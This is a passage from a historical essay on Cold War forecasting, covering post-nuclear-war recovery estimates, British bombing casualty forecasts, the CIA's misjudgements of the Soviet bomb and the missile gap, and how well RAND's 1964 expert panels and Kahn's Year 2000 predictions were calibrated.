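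Winter's method could show that recovery was impossible after a given attack, because no organisation can produce more than its resources allow. It could not show that recovery would happen, because people might organise themselves too poorly to produce that much. He tentatively estimated the attack sizes at which a lasting economy became unlikely without preparations. His conclusions are more modest than those in Kahn's table and easier to defend.

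### Past disasters as a reference class

Jack Hirshleifer, another RAND economist, wrote in *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster* (1955) that the social and political consequences of bombing might well outweigh the material ones, though people had given them comparatively little thought. Useful resources might lie idle because nobody could put them to work.

In April 1963 he finished a survey of major historical disasters for the Air Force. *Essential UCLA School of Economics* (Essential Scholars, 2023) calls it a pioneering study. He found no support in the historical record for the "regression to savagery" of popular fiction. Some societies had collapsed without much physical destruction, and he attributed this to threats to property or a breakdown of money that had stopped people from trading (reproduced in DBx, *Quotation of the Day*, 2021). Russia after the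 1917 revolution fits this description. Its factories were mostly still standing when the currency became worthless and city dwellers left for the countryside to find food.

Hirshleifer (1965), in *Economic Recovery*, concluded that the survivors of a nuclear war should expect hardship, but that history did not justify pessimism about eventual recovery. Bombing had wrecked Germany and Japan, yet both were considerable economic powers again within ten years. In *Disaster and Recovery*, Hirshleifer quotes John Stuart Mill, who remarked in the nineteenth century on how fast countries recover from war. Mill argued that people use up and replace most of a country's wealth every few years anyway, so a population that survives with its skills soon replaces what the enemy destroyed.

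Mill's explanation also shows where this reference class fails, because a nuclear attack might kill much of the population, and their skills would be lost with them. Each historical case resembles only part of a nuclear war. The Black Death, which *Disaster and Recovery* (Hirshleifer 1966) examined separately, killed perhaps a third of the people of western Europe but left their barns and ploughs intact. Bombing destroyed German cities, but most Germans survived, and American food and money helped them afterwards.

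Kahn's favourite example of recovery was the Soviet Union, which lost about a tenth of its people and a third of its wealth in the Second World War and by his account had recovered by 1951. But those losses were spread over four years, its government never stopped working, and its eastern factories were out of the Germans' reach. At a conference session transcribed as *Problems of Post-Attack Recovery*, one participant said that applying such experience to a general nuclear war required "quantum jumps". The discussion had begun with the question of what would have happened to the bombed countries in the first winter after 1945 without outside help.

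The evidence on mass death without destruction, and on destruction without mass death, is quite good and fairly encouraging. There is almost no evidence on the two together, and Kahn's study had the same gap.

### The panic that rarely came

Officials in the early 1950s worried that panic would do more harm than the bombs. Project East River, a large civil defence study that a group of universities completed for the government in 1952, treated panic as one of the main dangers of an atomic attack. In 1953, Val Peterson, head of the Federal Civil Defense Administration, wrote in a magazine that panic could spread in a chain reaction more destructive than any explosive.

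There was already evidence against predictions of mass panic. Irving Janis, a psychologist who reviewed survivors' accounts from Hiroshima and Nagasaki for RAND, reported in *Air War and Emotional Stress* (1951) that uncontrolled panic seemed to have been uncommon. In a 1954 paper using University of Chicago interviews with people who had been through tornadoes, explosions and air crashes, the sociologist Enrico Quarantelli found that people panic mainly when they believe they are trapped and that the way out is closing. Usually they look for their families and help their neighbours. Disaster researchers also found that crowds tend to converge on a stricken place, so planners who prepared only to control fleeing crowds had overlooked the traffic heading in.

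These findings are strong evidence against predictions of immediate mass panic, but they show less about the months after an attack. A tornado is over in minutes, and no one has studied a population that has to stay in basements for two weeks to avoid radiation it cannot see.

### What Britain expected from the bomber

The British made a similar forecast before the Second World War, and we know how it turned out. No country had suffered a long campaign of heavy bombing, but the government needed to know how many hospital beds and coffins to prepare. Richard Titmuss, the official historian of Britain's wartime social policy, records that in 1937 planners expected a sixty-day German campaign to kill 600,000 people and injure 1.2 million.

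Before the Second World War, British planners based their estimate of bombing casualties on German raids on London in the First World War, which had caused about 50 casualties per ton of bombs. If Germany dropped 600 tons a day for sixty days, there would be 600 × 60 × 50 = 1.8 million casualties. The planners assumed that about a third of them, or 600,000 people, would die. German bombs and rockets killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain in almost six years of war, a tenth of the deaths that planners had expected in two months.

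The error came from the death rate, not the tonnage. The forecast assumed 36,000 tons of bombs, and Germany dropped roughly twice that over the whole war. But the planners expected about 17 deaths per ton, and the actual figure was below 1, so their rate was about 20 times too high. They based it on a small number of raids on London, which resembled what they feared. Some of those raids had caught people in crowded streets with no warning. All the German raids of the First World War together, including those by airship, had caused fewer than 20 casualties per ton, a much lower rate than that of the London raids the planners used.

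The forecast saved lives by prompting the government to build shelters and evacuate children, but not enough to explain an error this large. A count in London in November 1940 found that only about 40 per cent of people used any kind of shelter at night. Even if every shelter had given complete protection, this would have cut deaths by 40 per cent, while the forecast rate was twenty times too high. Evacuation and blackouts also helped, but they cannot plausibly account for the rest.

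The forecasters also overestimated the psychological damage. In 1938 a group of psychiatrists told the government to expect three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other nervous disorders in the first six months. Hospitals saw no such wave. Officials also expected far too many deaths and stockpiled coffins, but they did little to prepare for homelessness, the most common result of an air raid. Bombing made about two and a quarter million people homeless between September 1940 and May 1941, more than thirty for every civilian killed in the whole war.

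Overestimating also did harm. Fear of bombing was among the reasons British ministers gave way to Hitler at Munich in 1938. Kahn often cited Munich because he thought a government convinced that war meant annihilation would have to yield to any opponent who was not bluffing. The British record supports him on this point, but it gives no reason to think that forecasts of nuclear deaths were also too high. The British planners had overestimated the casualty rate for high explosives, and physicists had measured the effects of nuclear weapons much more thoroughly.

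### Fantasy documents

*On Thermonuclear War* horrified reviewers. James Newman called it "a moral tract on mass murder" in *Scientific American*, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuclear Philosopher* (2005). His objection is to the subject and does not show that any of the estimates were wrong.

The sociologist Lee Clarke made a more useful criticism in *Mission Improbable* (1999). He calls plans for such events "fantasy documents", which organisations write for disasters they have never experienced and have no real ability to control. The plans reassure the public, and perhaps the planners, by likening the unknown to something familiar. For instance, they compare an evacuation before a nuclear attack to a very large rush hour. Another of Clarke's examples, a plan for oil spills in Alaska, was tested when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in 1989. The company responsible for the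 first response arrived hours late with far too little equipment.

Kahn's forecast does not fit the description of a fantasy document neatly, because he told Congress that he had no faith in his own calculation. But people who repeat such numbers tend to leave out the warnings. Time's *The Atom* reported after the 1959 hearings that the scientists and the subcommittee had concluded that the nation "could and would survive". The description also fits some parts of the forecast much better than others. Fallout decays at a known rate, so we can predict that two weeks in a good shelter will reduce a person's radiation dose without having observed a nuclear war. No comparable knowledge supports the estimate that rebuilding the cities would take ten years.

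In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, studied the subject again at the request of a Senate committee. Its report, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, covers cases from an attack on a single city to an all-out exchange. The analysts gave ranges for the immediate deaths but did not estimate how many years recovery would take, and they held that the effects nobody could calculate were at least as important as those they could. Some of these effects depend on chance. According to Atomic Archive's text of the report, fallout in January would do only indirect damage to farming, but fallout just before the harvest would probably make it unsafe to bring the crops in.

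The analysts wrote that even a few million people could run a reasonably modern economy in favourable circumstances, which is close to what Kahn believed. But they doubted whether the survivors could organise themselves in time, the question that Winter had set aside in 1963. An appendix reproduced by Atomic Archive, written twenty-one years after RAND's report, reviews the government's studies and finds that the issues of national recovery had "not even been properly formulated for analysis".

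### Is refusing to estimate a choice?

Kahn answered critics of his numbers by arguing that people are right to distrust calculations, but that an analysis without numbers can mislead just as much (quoted in John Wohlstetter, *Herman Kahn*, 2010). Numbers are also the only way to communicate even a hunch accurately. If a writer says a war would be "devastating", readers cannot tell whether that means 2 million deaths or 100 million.

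Kahn was right that a government that spends nothing on shelters is acting on an estimate that they would save too few lives to be worth the money, and that it is better to state the estimate so that others can criticize it. But his argument does not justify presenting a hunch as a single figure. Kahn said that he was careful to use words such as "about" and "might", yet his table has no ranges. RAND's own study estimated that recovery from one kind of war would take 5 to 15 years, a threefold spread, and the uncertainty for a war with 80 million dead must have been much larger.

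A rough estimate was enough to judge the cheap programme. Suppose the chance of war was only 1 per cent and the $500 million would save 20 million lives if war came. The expected saving would be 200,000 lives, at $2,500 each. Even if Kahn had overstated the benefit tenfold, the cost would be only $25,000 a life. This calculation does not depend on how long recovery would take.

This calculation assumes that civil defence does not change the chance of war, but RAND's analysts hoped that civil defence would change American behaviour, and expected it to give the United States more freedom of action in foreign policy. Kahn wanted the Soviet Union to believe that Americans might fight over an attack on Europe, which they would be more likely to do if they expected to survive. In a 1960 article, he called reluctance to prepare for fighting and surviving a war "close to irresponsible". He believed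 that these preparations would deter the Soviet Union and so make war less likely.

If he was wrong, the shelters could have led to more deaths. Suppose a war would kill 50 million Americans without the programme and 30 million with it. The programme reduces expected deaths only if it raises the probability of war by less than two thirds, for example from 3 per cent to less than 5. Its effect on that probability depended on how Soviet leaders reacted to American shelters and on what they were building themselves.

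## Why did American estimates of Soviet weapons miss?

Soviet leaders hid what they were building, so American officials also had to forecast Soviet weapons. These forecasts could be checked within a few years, unlike forecasts of recovery after a war. The two best known were wrong in opposite directions. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) expected the first Soviet atomic bomb about four years later than it came. A decade later, American intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to deploy far more long-range missiles than it did.

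### The bomb that came early

In October 1946 the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates forecast that the Soviet Union would be able to produce an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) shows that the forecast became less accurate as the analysts did more work. By December 1947 they doubted that the Soviet Union could build a bomb before 1953. Their *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, sent to President Truman in July 1948, gave mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. They repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

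The forecast depended mainly on uranium. The United States and its allies controlled nearly all the known high-grade ore, which was at least 50 per cent uranium, while the Soviet Union often had to use ore with 1 or 2 per cent. Prewar geological surveys suggested that Soviet reserves were small, and Western governments restricted exports of refining equipment. The analysts concluded that a shortage of uranium would cancel out whatever the Russians gained from captured German scientists or from spies.

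American analysts credited the Soviet Union with about 2,700 tons of uranium in all, but they had evidence that it had more. Around the start of 1947, an informant at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in Soviet-occupied Germany, reported that the plant was making 30 tons of purified calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no plausible use except separating uranium metal from its ore, and shipping papers showed that three carloads had gone to a uranium plant near Moscow. That much calcium was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, a rate that would have used up 2,700 tons in less than four years. The analysts could have concluded that the reserves were larger than they thought, but they kept their estimate and decided that the Soviet project was going badly.

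Some scientists had come closer with less information. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and James Conant told the Secretary of War that any country with good scientific resources could catch up with the American project in three or four years. In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists under the physicist James Franck gave a similar figure, counting from the first demonstration of the bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima. Franck's committee reasoned that Soviet physicists already knew enough to retrace the American steps, even if the Americans kept their secrets. It also thought the United States could not count on the Soviet Union lacking large uranium deposits, since the country covered a fifth of the world's land.

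This does not show that scientists were generally better forecasters. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project and knew as much about it as anyone, thought the Russians might need twenty years. The accurate forecasters were also somewhat lucky, because they did not account for spies, who by most historians' estimates saved the Soviet project a year or two. Without the spies, the first Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951, within the CIA's original range.

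### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a warhead to the United States in about half an hour. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. In November the American intelligence agencies forecast in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that the Soviet Union could have 500 of these missiles by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. In December, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), they brought the date forward to between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

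The journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number 500 to an earlier scare, in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprint in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. At a Moscow air show in 1955, American attachés counted 28 heavy bombers. Air Force analysts assumed that the Soviet Union had built about twice as many, and their forecasts soon reached 500 or more. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs and found that the factory was making bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. The Air Force replied that the sample was too small. Sputnik ended the argument because the Air Force could then replace the bombers in its forecast with 500 missiles.

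Also in November 1957, a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower the *Gaither Report* (1957), named after its first chairman, Rowan Gaither. The panel warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union might be able to launch a missile attack to which American bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable". It called the next two years critical and recommended fallout shelters for the whole country. Congress's Joint Committee on Defense Production reprinted the report as *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1976), with a foreword noting that several of the panel's other forecasts, such as a breakthrough in hunting submarines, had also failed. The panel took its figures for Soviet strength from the intelligence agencies, so its warning did not independently confirm theirs.

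The agencies started to disagree in 1960. The table shows how many ICBM launchers each expected the Soviet Union to have in mid-1961. The CIA's figure in the last row is for September instead.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 185 | about 140 |
| August 1960 | between the other two | about 200 | about 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
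| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 |

The CIA's later count for mid-1961 was four launchers. Forecasts for mid-1963 were somewhat closer, because by then the Soviet Union had started to build in earnest. In August 1960 the Air Force expected 700 launchers by mid-1963, the CIA 400 and the Army and Navy 200, while the actual number was 91.

### Ability, intention and missing evidence

The 1957 figure of 500 was an estimate of what the Soviet Union could build, but many readers took it as a forecast of what it would build. In the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, from February 1960, the agencies tried to estimate what Soviet leaders intended. They calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 launchers to be very sure of severely damaging American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. They saw no sign of the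 crash programme needed to reach that number by mid-1961, so they estimated 140 to 200. But they were still inferring Soviet plans partly from an American calculation of what an attack would need. The August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, admitted that such calculations varied too much to be a reliable guide.

In about 1958, Soviet leaders decided to deploy only a few of their first ICBMs and wait for a smaller model, which no calculation of this kind could have revealed. The first ICBM was enormous, needed a huge amount of ground equipment, and used super-cooled fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. But it worked well for launching satellites, so tests continued, and American analysts took the tests as a sign that the Soviet Union would deploy the missile widely.

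With the bomb, the analysts had made the opposite mistake and underestimated Soviet ability. They thought the Soviet Union was short of uranium, so they gave too little weight to how badly Stalin wanted a bomb. In both cases they had better information about materials and factories than about Soviet decisions, and they relied too heavily on it.

The estimators also had little direct evidence about missiles. By April 1960 a working group had examined about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only one, the test range. According to the CIA's history, the estimators did not take the lack of firm evidence for missile sites to mean that there were none. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence was negative, and that setting it aside as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

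The Army was right in principle, because finding no missile sites is evidence that there are few. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that American aircraft had photographed a quarter of the places where sites might be. The chance of missing every site would be 0.75², or 56 per cent, if there were two, and 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent, if there were twenty. Finding nothing would be nearly 180 times as likely with two sites as with twenty. The real evidence was weaker, because the Soviet Union might have hidden its missiles or put them where the aircraft did not fly. Intelligence officers at the Air Force's bomber command argued that missiles were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries. Photographs of empty fields could not count against that theory, so they gave the analysts who held it no reason to lower their estimates.

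### Judging Soviet planners by American ones

Analysts filled gaps in their evidence with American experience, a habit called mirror-imaging. In June 1947 they thought the Soviet Union had at best a small trial reactor. The Americans had reached that stage in December 1942 and tested a bomb 31 months later. Adding 31 months to June 1947 gives January 1950, the date the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb.

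American experience was very nearly the right timetable for the Soviet project, although Steury concludes that it was not a valid one. Soviet physicists started their first reactor in December 1946 and tested a bomb 32 months later. The analysts assumed a start date six months too late. More importantly, they treated the American pace as the fastest possible and thought the Russians would probably be years slower, even though the Russians knew that a bomb would work.

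The Air Force estimated Soviet missile production with a "learning curve" from American aircraft factories, which assumes that output rises at a predictable rate as workers gain practice. The curve can estimate how fast a factory could expand, but not whether its owners want it to. Analysts also thought Soviet leaders would see 1961 as their best chance to threaten the United States, because American planners worried about how exposed their own bomber bases would be that year.

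American experience could also help analysts judge Soviet forces correctly. Roland Inlow of the CIA learned from American missile contractors what a large programme involves. He calculated that the Soviet Union would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories to build the force in the estimates. His colleagues could attribute a few undiscovered launch sites to gaps in the photographs, but they found it much harder to explain why nobody had noticed so many workers.

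### Secrecy and budgets

Soviet secrecy caused much of the uncertainty, and Soviet leaders exploited it. In February 1959, Nikita Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union was mass-producing ICBMs. CIA analysts accepted this as fact in a paper that June.

American secrecy then made the mistake harder to catch. Congress did not know about the U-2, the spy plane that was photographing the Soviet Union, so Eisenhower could not tell his critics why he doubted there was a missile gap. After 1958 the CIA stopped sending the joint estimates to contractors, including RAND. Kaplan writes that RAND's analysts received only the Air Force's figures and did not know that other agencies had lower ones. To test their conclusions about the danger to American bombers, they assumed a Soviet attack with 150 or 250 missiles instead of 500, and thought this was cautious. By August 1960 the Army and Navy expected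 the Soviet Union to have about 50 launchers in the following year.

The CIA's history says that the agencies shared all their evidence and that the CIA consulted 40 outside advisers on missiles in 1958 and 1959. Its author, Howard Stoertz, had worked on the estimates. A CIA study in Bird and Bird's volume gives a less flattering account. Early in 1960 the Air Force briefed the other agencies on its long list of suspected launch sites but did not immediately share the data behind it. Outside critics could not have counted Soviet missiles better than the agencies could, but they might have asked why the forecast stayed at 500 when the weapon changed from a bomber to a missile.

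The military services also had money at stake. Forecasts of a large Soviet missile force helped the Air Force argue for more spending on its own bombers and missiles, and the Army and Navy competed with it for the same budget. In August 1960 the Air Force gave the highest forecast, the Army and Navy gave the lowest, and the CIA, which had no missiles to buy, was in between, as we would expect if self-interest shaped the forecasts. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest because they both build AI systems and forecast their risks.

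But the order is only suggestive evidence, since three positions arranged at random would fall in this order one time in six. The later estimates add little, because each agency mostly kept its earlier views. The State Department had no missile budget either, yet in February 1960 it expected a number near the top of the 140–200 range, and in June 1961 its figures were higher than the CIA's. Air Force officers may also have sincerely believed that missiles would decide the next war, and joined or stayed in the Air Force partly for that reason. Even the CIA's forecast for mid-1963 was more than four times too high, although the CIA had the least to gain from an exaggerated threat.

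A low forecast doesn't show that a service was free of bias either. Keith Brewer, the head of Naval Intelligence, had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb, because he could not imagine another country repeating the work he had done on the American one. The Navy's missile forecast was the closest, but perhaps only because its interests and its habit of underestimating the Soviet Union happened to push its estimate in the right direction. Large errors can also occur without a financial motive. The CIA's analysts predicted that the Soviet bomb would come much later than it did, and none of them stood to gain from that forecast.

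### What the satellites changed

In August 1960 Corona, a secret American satellite programme, returned its first film. That flight produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights over the country combined. In the spring of 1961 a Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, told the CIA and the British that the missile gap was a hoax, but in June the American intelligence agencies still estimated 50 to 100 launchers. Better photographs that summer showed that many suspected sites were not missile sites and that others were still under construction. On 21 September, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers.

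The estimate had fallen by about three quarters in fifteen weeks. Argument had also lowered the estimates, but much more slowly. By 1958 CIA scientists had noticed that the Soviet Union was testing few ICBMs. In August 1959 a panel of missile experts found that there had been only 15 tests since its last meeting, when it had expected 20 to 30. This persuaded most agencies that there was no crash programme, and the forecast for mid-1961 fell from as many as 500 missiles to at most 200 launchers. The agencies still disagreed, because each could explain the slow testing in its own way. Photographs of suspected launch sites left much less room for disagreement.

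The new evidence also improved forecasts of future launcher numbers. In September 1961 most agencies expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, and the actual figure was 91. The Air Force was unconvinced by the evidence. It still put the current force at about 50 and expected 250 by mid-1963. Analysts thought they had good coverage of only a little over half the areas most likely to contain launchers, so they still had to estimate what was in the rest. They also still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred launchers, which the photographs could neither prove nor disprove.

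Measurement also corrected the forecast of the Soviet bomb, but too late to be a warning. According to the National Security Archive, a provisional American network for detecting atomic tests was operating routinely by the spring of 1949. It picked up radioactive debris from the Soviet explosion within days. The CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949), written in October, noted that the bomb had come before even the earliest date analysts had thought possible. The network could detect a bomb only after it had gone off, whereas the satellites photographed launch sites and so could show that the missile estimates were wrong without anyone firing a missile.

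## How accurate were the long-range technology forecasts?

Intelligence analysts learned within a few years how many missiles the Soviet Union had built. In 1963 Olaf Helmer and Theodore Gordon, a consultant to RAND, started asking experts about developments up to fifty years away, from better weather forecasts to a base on Mars. RAND published the answers in 1964, and most of the experts' dates have now passed.

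### How a panel arrived at a date

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 of them answered at least one questionnaire. RAND employed 35 of these and used another 7 as consultants, so just over half had a tie to the organisation running the study. The outsiders included the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and Carl Hempel, whose strict view of prediction Helmer had argued against. The six panels covered science, population, automation, space, weapons and the prevention of war. Each panel answered four questionnaires, about two months apart. Members of the war-prevention panel put the chance of another major war within ten years at 10 per cent.

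The science panel listed inventions that the world urgently needed and could have within fifty years, and Gordon and Helmer reduced the answers to 49 items. In the second questionnaire, each expert divided 100 per cent among several future periods for each item, according to when it was likely to happen. The researchers then worked out the expert's "50% year", the year by which the expert gave the item an even chance of having happened. Suppose an expert gave 10 per cent to the years up to 1968, 20 per cent to the next four years and 40 per cent to the six after that. The running total is 30 per cent in 1972 and 70 per cent in 1978, so it reaches 50 per cent in about 1975. The panel's forecast was the median of its members' 50% years.

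For reliable weather forecasts, this median was 1975. A quarter of the experts gave a year before 1972 and a quarter gave one after 1988. In the third questionnaire, the researchers told the panel that it broadly agreed on "not within 5 but within 35 years", and invited anyone who strongly disagreed to say why. They then treated the item as settled, so the median stayed at 1975.

Other dates moved a long way. The median date for widely accepted drugs that change people's personalities went from 2050 to 2000 to 1983 over three rounds. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question between rounds, and some of the respondents had changed too. Depending on the panel, 36 to 53 per cent of members returned only one questionnaire. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the movement came from experts changing their minds. On repeated questions, the interquartile range typically shrank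 to about five eighths of its original width.

Gordon and Helmer warned that their method could only narrow down the dates of developments that one could already extrapolate from the present, and could not uncover unexpected breakthroughs. One respondent went further and wrote that nobody can predict the future successfully, because it depends on discoveries and inventions that nobody has made yet.

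### Nineteen dates that have passed

A median date is a claim that the development is as likely to come before that year as after it. If a panel is well calibrated, about half of its items should have happened by their median years. A much higher share would mean the dates were too late, and a much lower share would mean they were too early. A single item can't show whether a panel is well calibrated, because even a perfect forecaster's median dates would be too late for about half of the items.

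To choose items without regard to how they turned out, one can take every development for which Gordon and Helmer's main text gives a numerical final median date that has passed. Nineteen qualify, from the science, automation and space panels. Fourteen come from a list of items that Gordon and Helmer thought might matter for future weapons, and the other five are examples they used to explain their method. For the link between brain and computer, the table uses the science panel's date because the automation panel gave an earlier date, 2010.

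| Development | Median year | What happened | By the median year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed inspection and destruction of satellites | 1967 | American missiles could destroy satellites by 1964; a Soviet craft approached and destroyed one in 1968 | Arguably |
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | Intelsat covered the world in 1969 | No |
| Crewed inspection of satellites | 1970 | An astronaut visited an abandoned target craft in 1966 | Yes |
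| Simple, cheap and effective contraception | 1970 | The pill was on sale in the US in 1960 | Yes |
| Synthetic materials for very light construction | 1971 | Carbon fibre and Kevlar | Yes |
| Air traffic control that tracks all aircraft | 1974 | Many light aircraft still fly untracked | No |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | Fairly good for a day ahead | Arguably |
| Widespread automatic decisions in industrial and national planning | 1979 | Computers helped planners, who still decided | No |
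| Widely accepted drugs to change personality | 1983 | Tranquillisers such as Valium were common | Arguably |
| Controlled fusion power | 1986 | No power station uses it | No |
| Machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | Roughly the mid-2020s | No |
| Control of regional weather at acceptable cost | 1990 | Has not happened | No |
| Propellant made on the Moon | 1990 | Has not happened | No |
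| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Separate vaccines for particular diseases | No |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | French doctors reported success in 2000 | Yes |
| Commercial travel by ballistic rocket | 2000 | Has not happened | No |
| Link between brain and computer that extends intelligence | 2020 | Implants let some paralysed people control computers | No |
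| Animals bred for simple labour | 2020 | Has not happened | No |
| World agreements sharing out the gains from automation | 2024 | Has not happened | No |

Four of the nineteen developments clearly happened by their median forecast year, and three more did on a generous reading. A calibrated panel would be expected to get nine or ten. If the items were independent, such a panel would get four or fewer about 1 per cent of the time, but seven or fewer about 18 per cent of the time. The strength of the evidence against the panels therefore depends on how the three loosely worded items are read. The items also aren't fully independent, because experts who overestimate the pace of space travel will get several of them wrong at once.

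Gordon and Helmer also asked each expert for the year by which they were 90 per cent confident an item would happen, which allows a clearer test. For items expected by 2000, that year was typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 per cent year. The experts gave fusion power an even chance of arriving within 22 years, so by this rule they were 90 per cent confident of having it within about 40, or by 2004. Fourteen items have now passed their 90 per cent dates. If the experts' confidence had been justified, twelve or thirteen would have happened in time, but only five clearly did, or seven if weather forecasts and personality drugs are counted. The experts were far too confident that the items would happen at all.

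### Extrapolating programmes that were already under way

The panels forecast the near future well. All five items they expected by 1971 had happened by then, though two came a year later than forecast. But when the panels made their forecasts, engineers were already working on most of these items, and contraceptive pills had been on sale for four years. Of the fourteen items due from 1974 onwards, only the correction of genetic defects clearly arrived on time.

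The space panel seems to have extrapolated the political commitment of the early 1960s as well as the technology. Gordon and Helmer's summary of the world in 1984 includes a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. Neither has happened. NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at over 4 per cent in 1966 and was about 1 per cent by the mid-1970s, and the last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972. The engineering was difficult, but the projects were delayed mainly because Congress and successive presidents did not want to pay for them.

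Some errors were pessimistic. The automation panel expected people to receive newspapers electronically and print them at home shortly after 2000, some years after its date for a machine with an IQ above 150. Readers could print newspapers from the web by the mid-1990s, while the machine took until the 2020s. The IQ forecast also shows that a panel can converge on a range that excludes the right date. The middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025 on the third questionnaire, which includes roughly the right date, but only from 1984 to 2000 on the fourth.

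The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. From the panel's starting figure of about 3.1 billion in 1963, growth at the then-common rate of roughly 2 per cent a year would have produced 6.4 billion. Gordon and Helmer noticed that their experts' estimates were well below a simple extrapolation of past growth, and wondered whether another round or two would have made the panel less optimistic. Bauman (2020) points out in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* that the panel forecast 8 billion people for 2100, and the world already had 7.8 billion in 2020.

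### Experts against trend lines

The population example fits a pattern that Carie Mullins, an engineer at the consultancy Bryce Space and Technology, found in a larger sample. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) examined 769 forecasts from 16 documents, nearly all published between the 1960s and 1990, and determined the outcomes of 435. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast's time span before or after the predicted date. For example, a 1964 forecast for 1984 spans twenty years, so the event had to happen between 1978 and 1990.

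By this standard, 11 of the 61 forecasts from the 1964 RAND study succeeded. That is 18 per cent, though Mullins gives 16.4 per cent, the rate for 10 successes. Even a perfectly calibrated panel would have scored below 100 per cent, because it would have been uncertain about the dates. If its 90 per cent dates were 1.8 times as far in the future as its 50 per cent dates, it would have expected between 37 and 50 per cent of the events to fall inside Mullins's window, depending on how it spread its probabilities. The RAND panels' success rate was less than half of even the lower figure.

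Across the whole sample, forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48 per cent of the time and forecasts from expert opinion 16 per cent. This gap is too large to be luck, but it is weaker evidence about experts in general than it seems. All but one of the expert forecasts came from the RAND study, so the comparison is largely between one study and several others. The subjects also differed. Many of the trend forecasts were the United Nations' estimates of urban and rural population, which change slowly, while the RAND panels had to predict dates for things that nobody had yet invented.

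Mullins also concludes that every method beats an uninformed guess, but her results do not show this for expert opinion. She estimates that a random guesser would succeed 21 per cent of the time, while the experts succeeded 17 per cent of the time after she removed a few extreme misses. She tested whether each method was worse than guessing and found no evidence that the experts were, but with so few forecasts the test could easily have missed a small difference.

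Her finding that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late is also doubtful, because an event that never happened has no date to compare with the forecast. Only 19 of the remaining 58 expert forecasts could be compared with an actual date. Those 19 events came on average six years sooner than the experts expected, but the experts look cautious only because the average leaves out events that never happened, such as the building of lunar bases.

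She found no difference in success between forecasts for ten years ahead and forecasts for more than twenty. This is partly because her definition of success allowed larger errors over longer time spans. A ten-year forecast could be off by up to three years and still count as a success, while a thirty-year forecast could be off by up to nine.

### Kahn's hundred innovations

Herman Kahn, who had left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute, published *The Year 2000* with Anthony Wiener in 1967. The book lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts from industry and universities rate each item from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a truly remarkable prediction that had come true, a 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, a 3 meant something that had not happened yet, and a 5 meant a forecast that left the judge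 wondering what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. Albright counted an item as correct if its average rating was 2 or better, and about 45 per cent of the items met that standard.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, argues that Kahn and Wiener were greatly overconfident. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely to happen by 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90 to 95 per cent of cases. That wording is ambiguous, but they also listed 25 "less likely" possibilities, which they described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. This means probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. They must therefore have given the 100 items on the main list probabilities above 83 per cent, so at least 83 of them should have happened.

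Albright's rule may have been a little harsh. If seven of the eight judges gave an item a 2, meaning they thought it had come true, and the other gave it a 3, the average was 2.125 and the item failed. But a few borderline cases could not raise the figure from 45 to 83. Mullins used a different rule and a different selection of forecasts from the same book, and scored 12 out of 32 (38 per cent) as successes.

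The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses of lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, nuclear explosives for mining and excavation, and affordable defence against ballistic missiles. Companies and households bought computers and communications as prices fell each year. Hibernation needed a biological discovery that nobody has made, and public opposition helped end the American programme for excavating with nuclear explosives.

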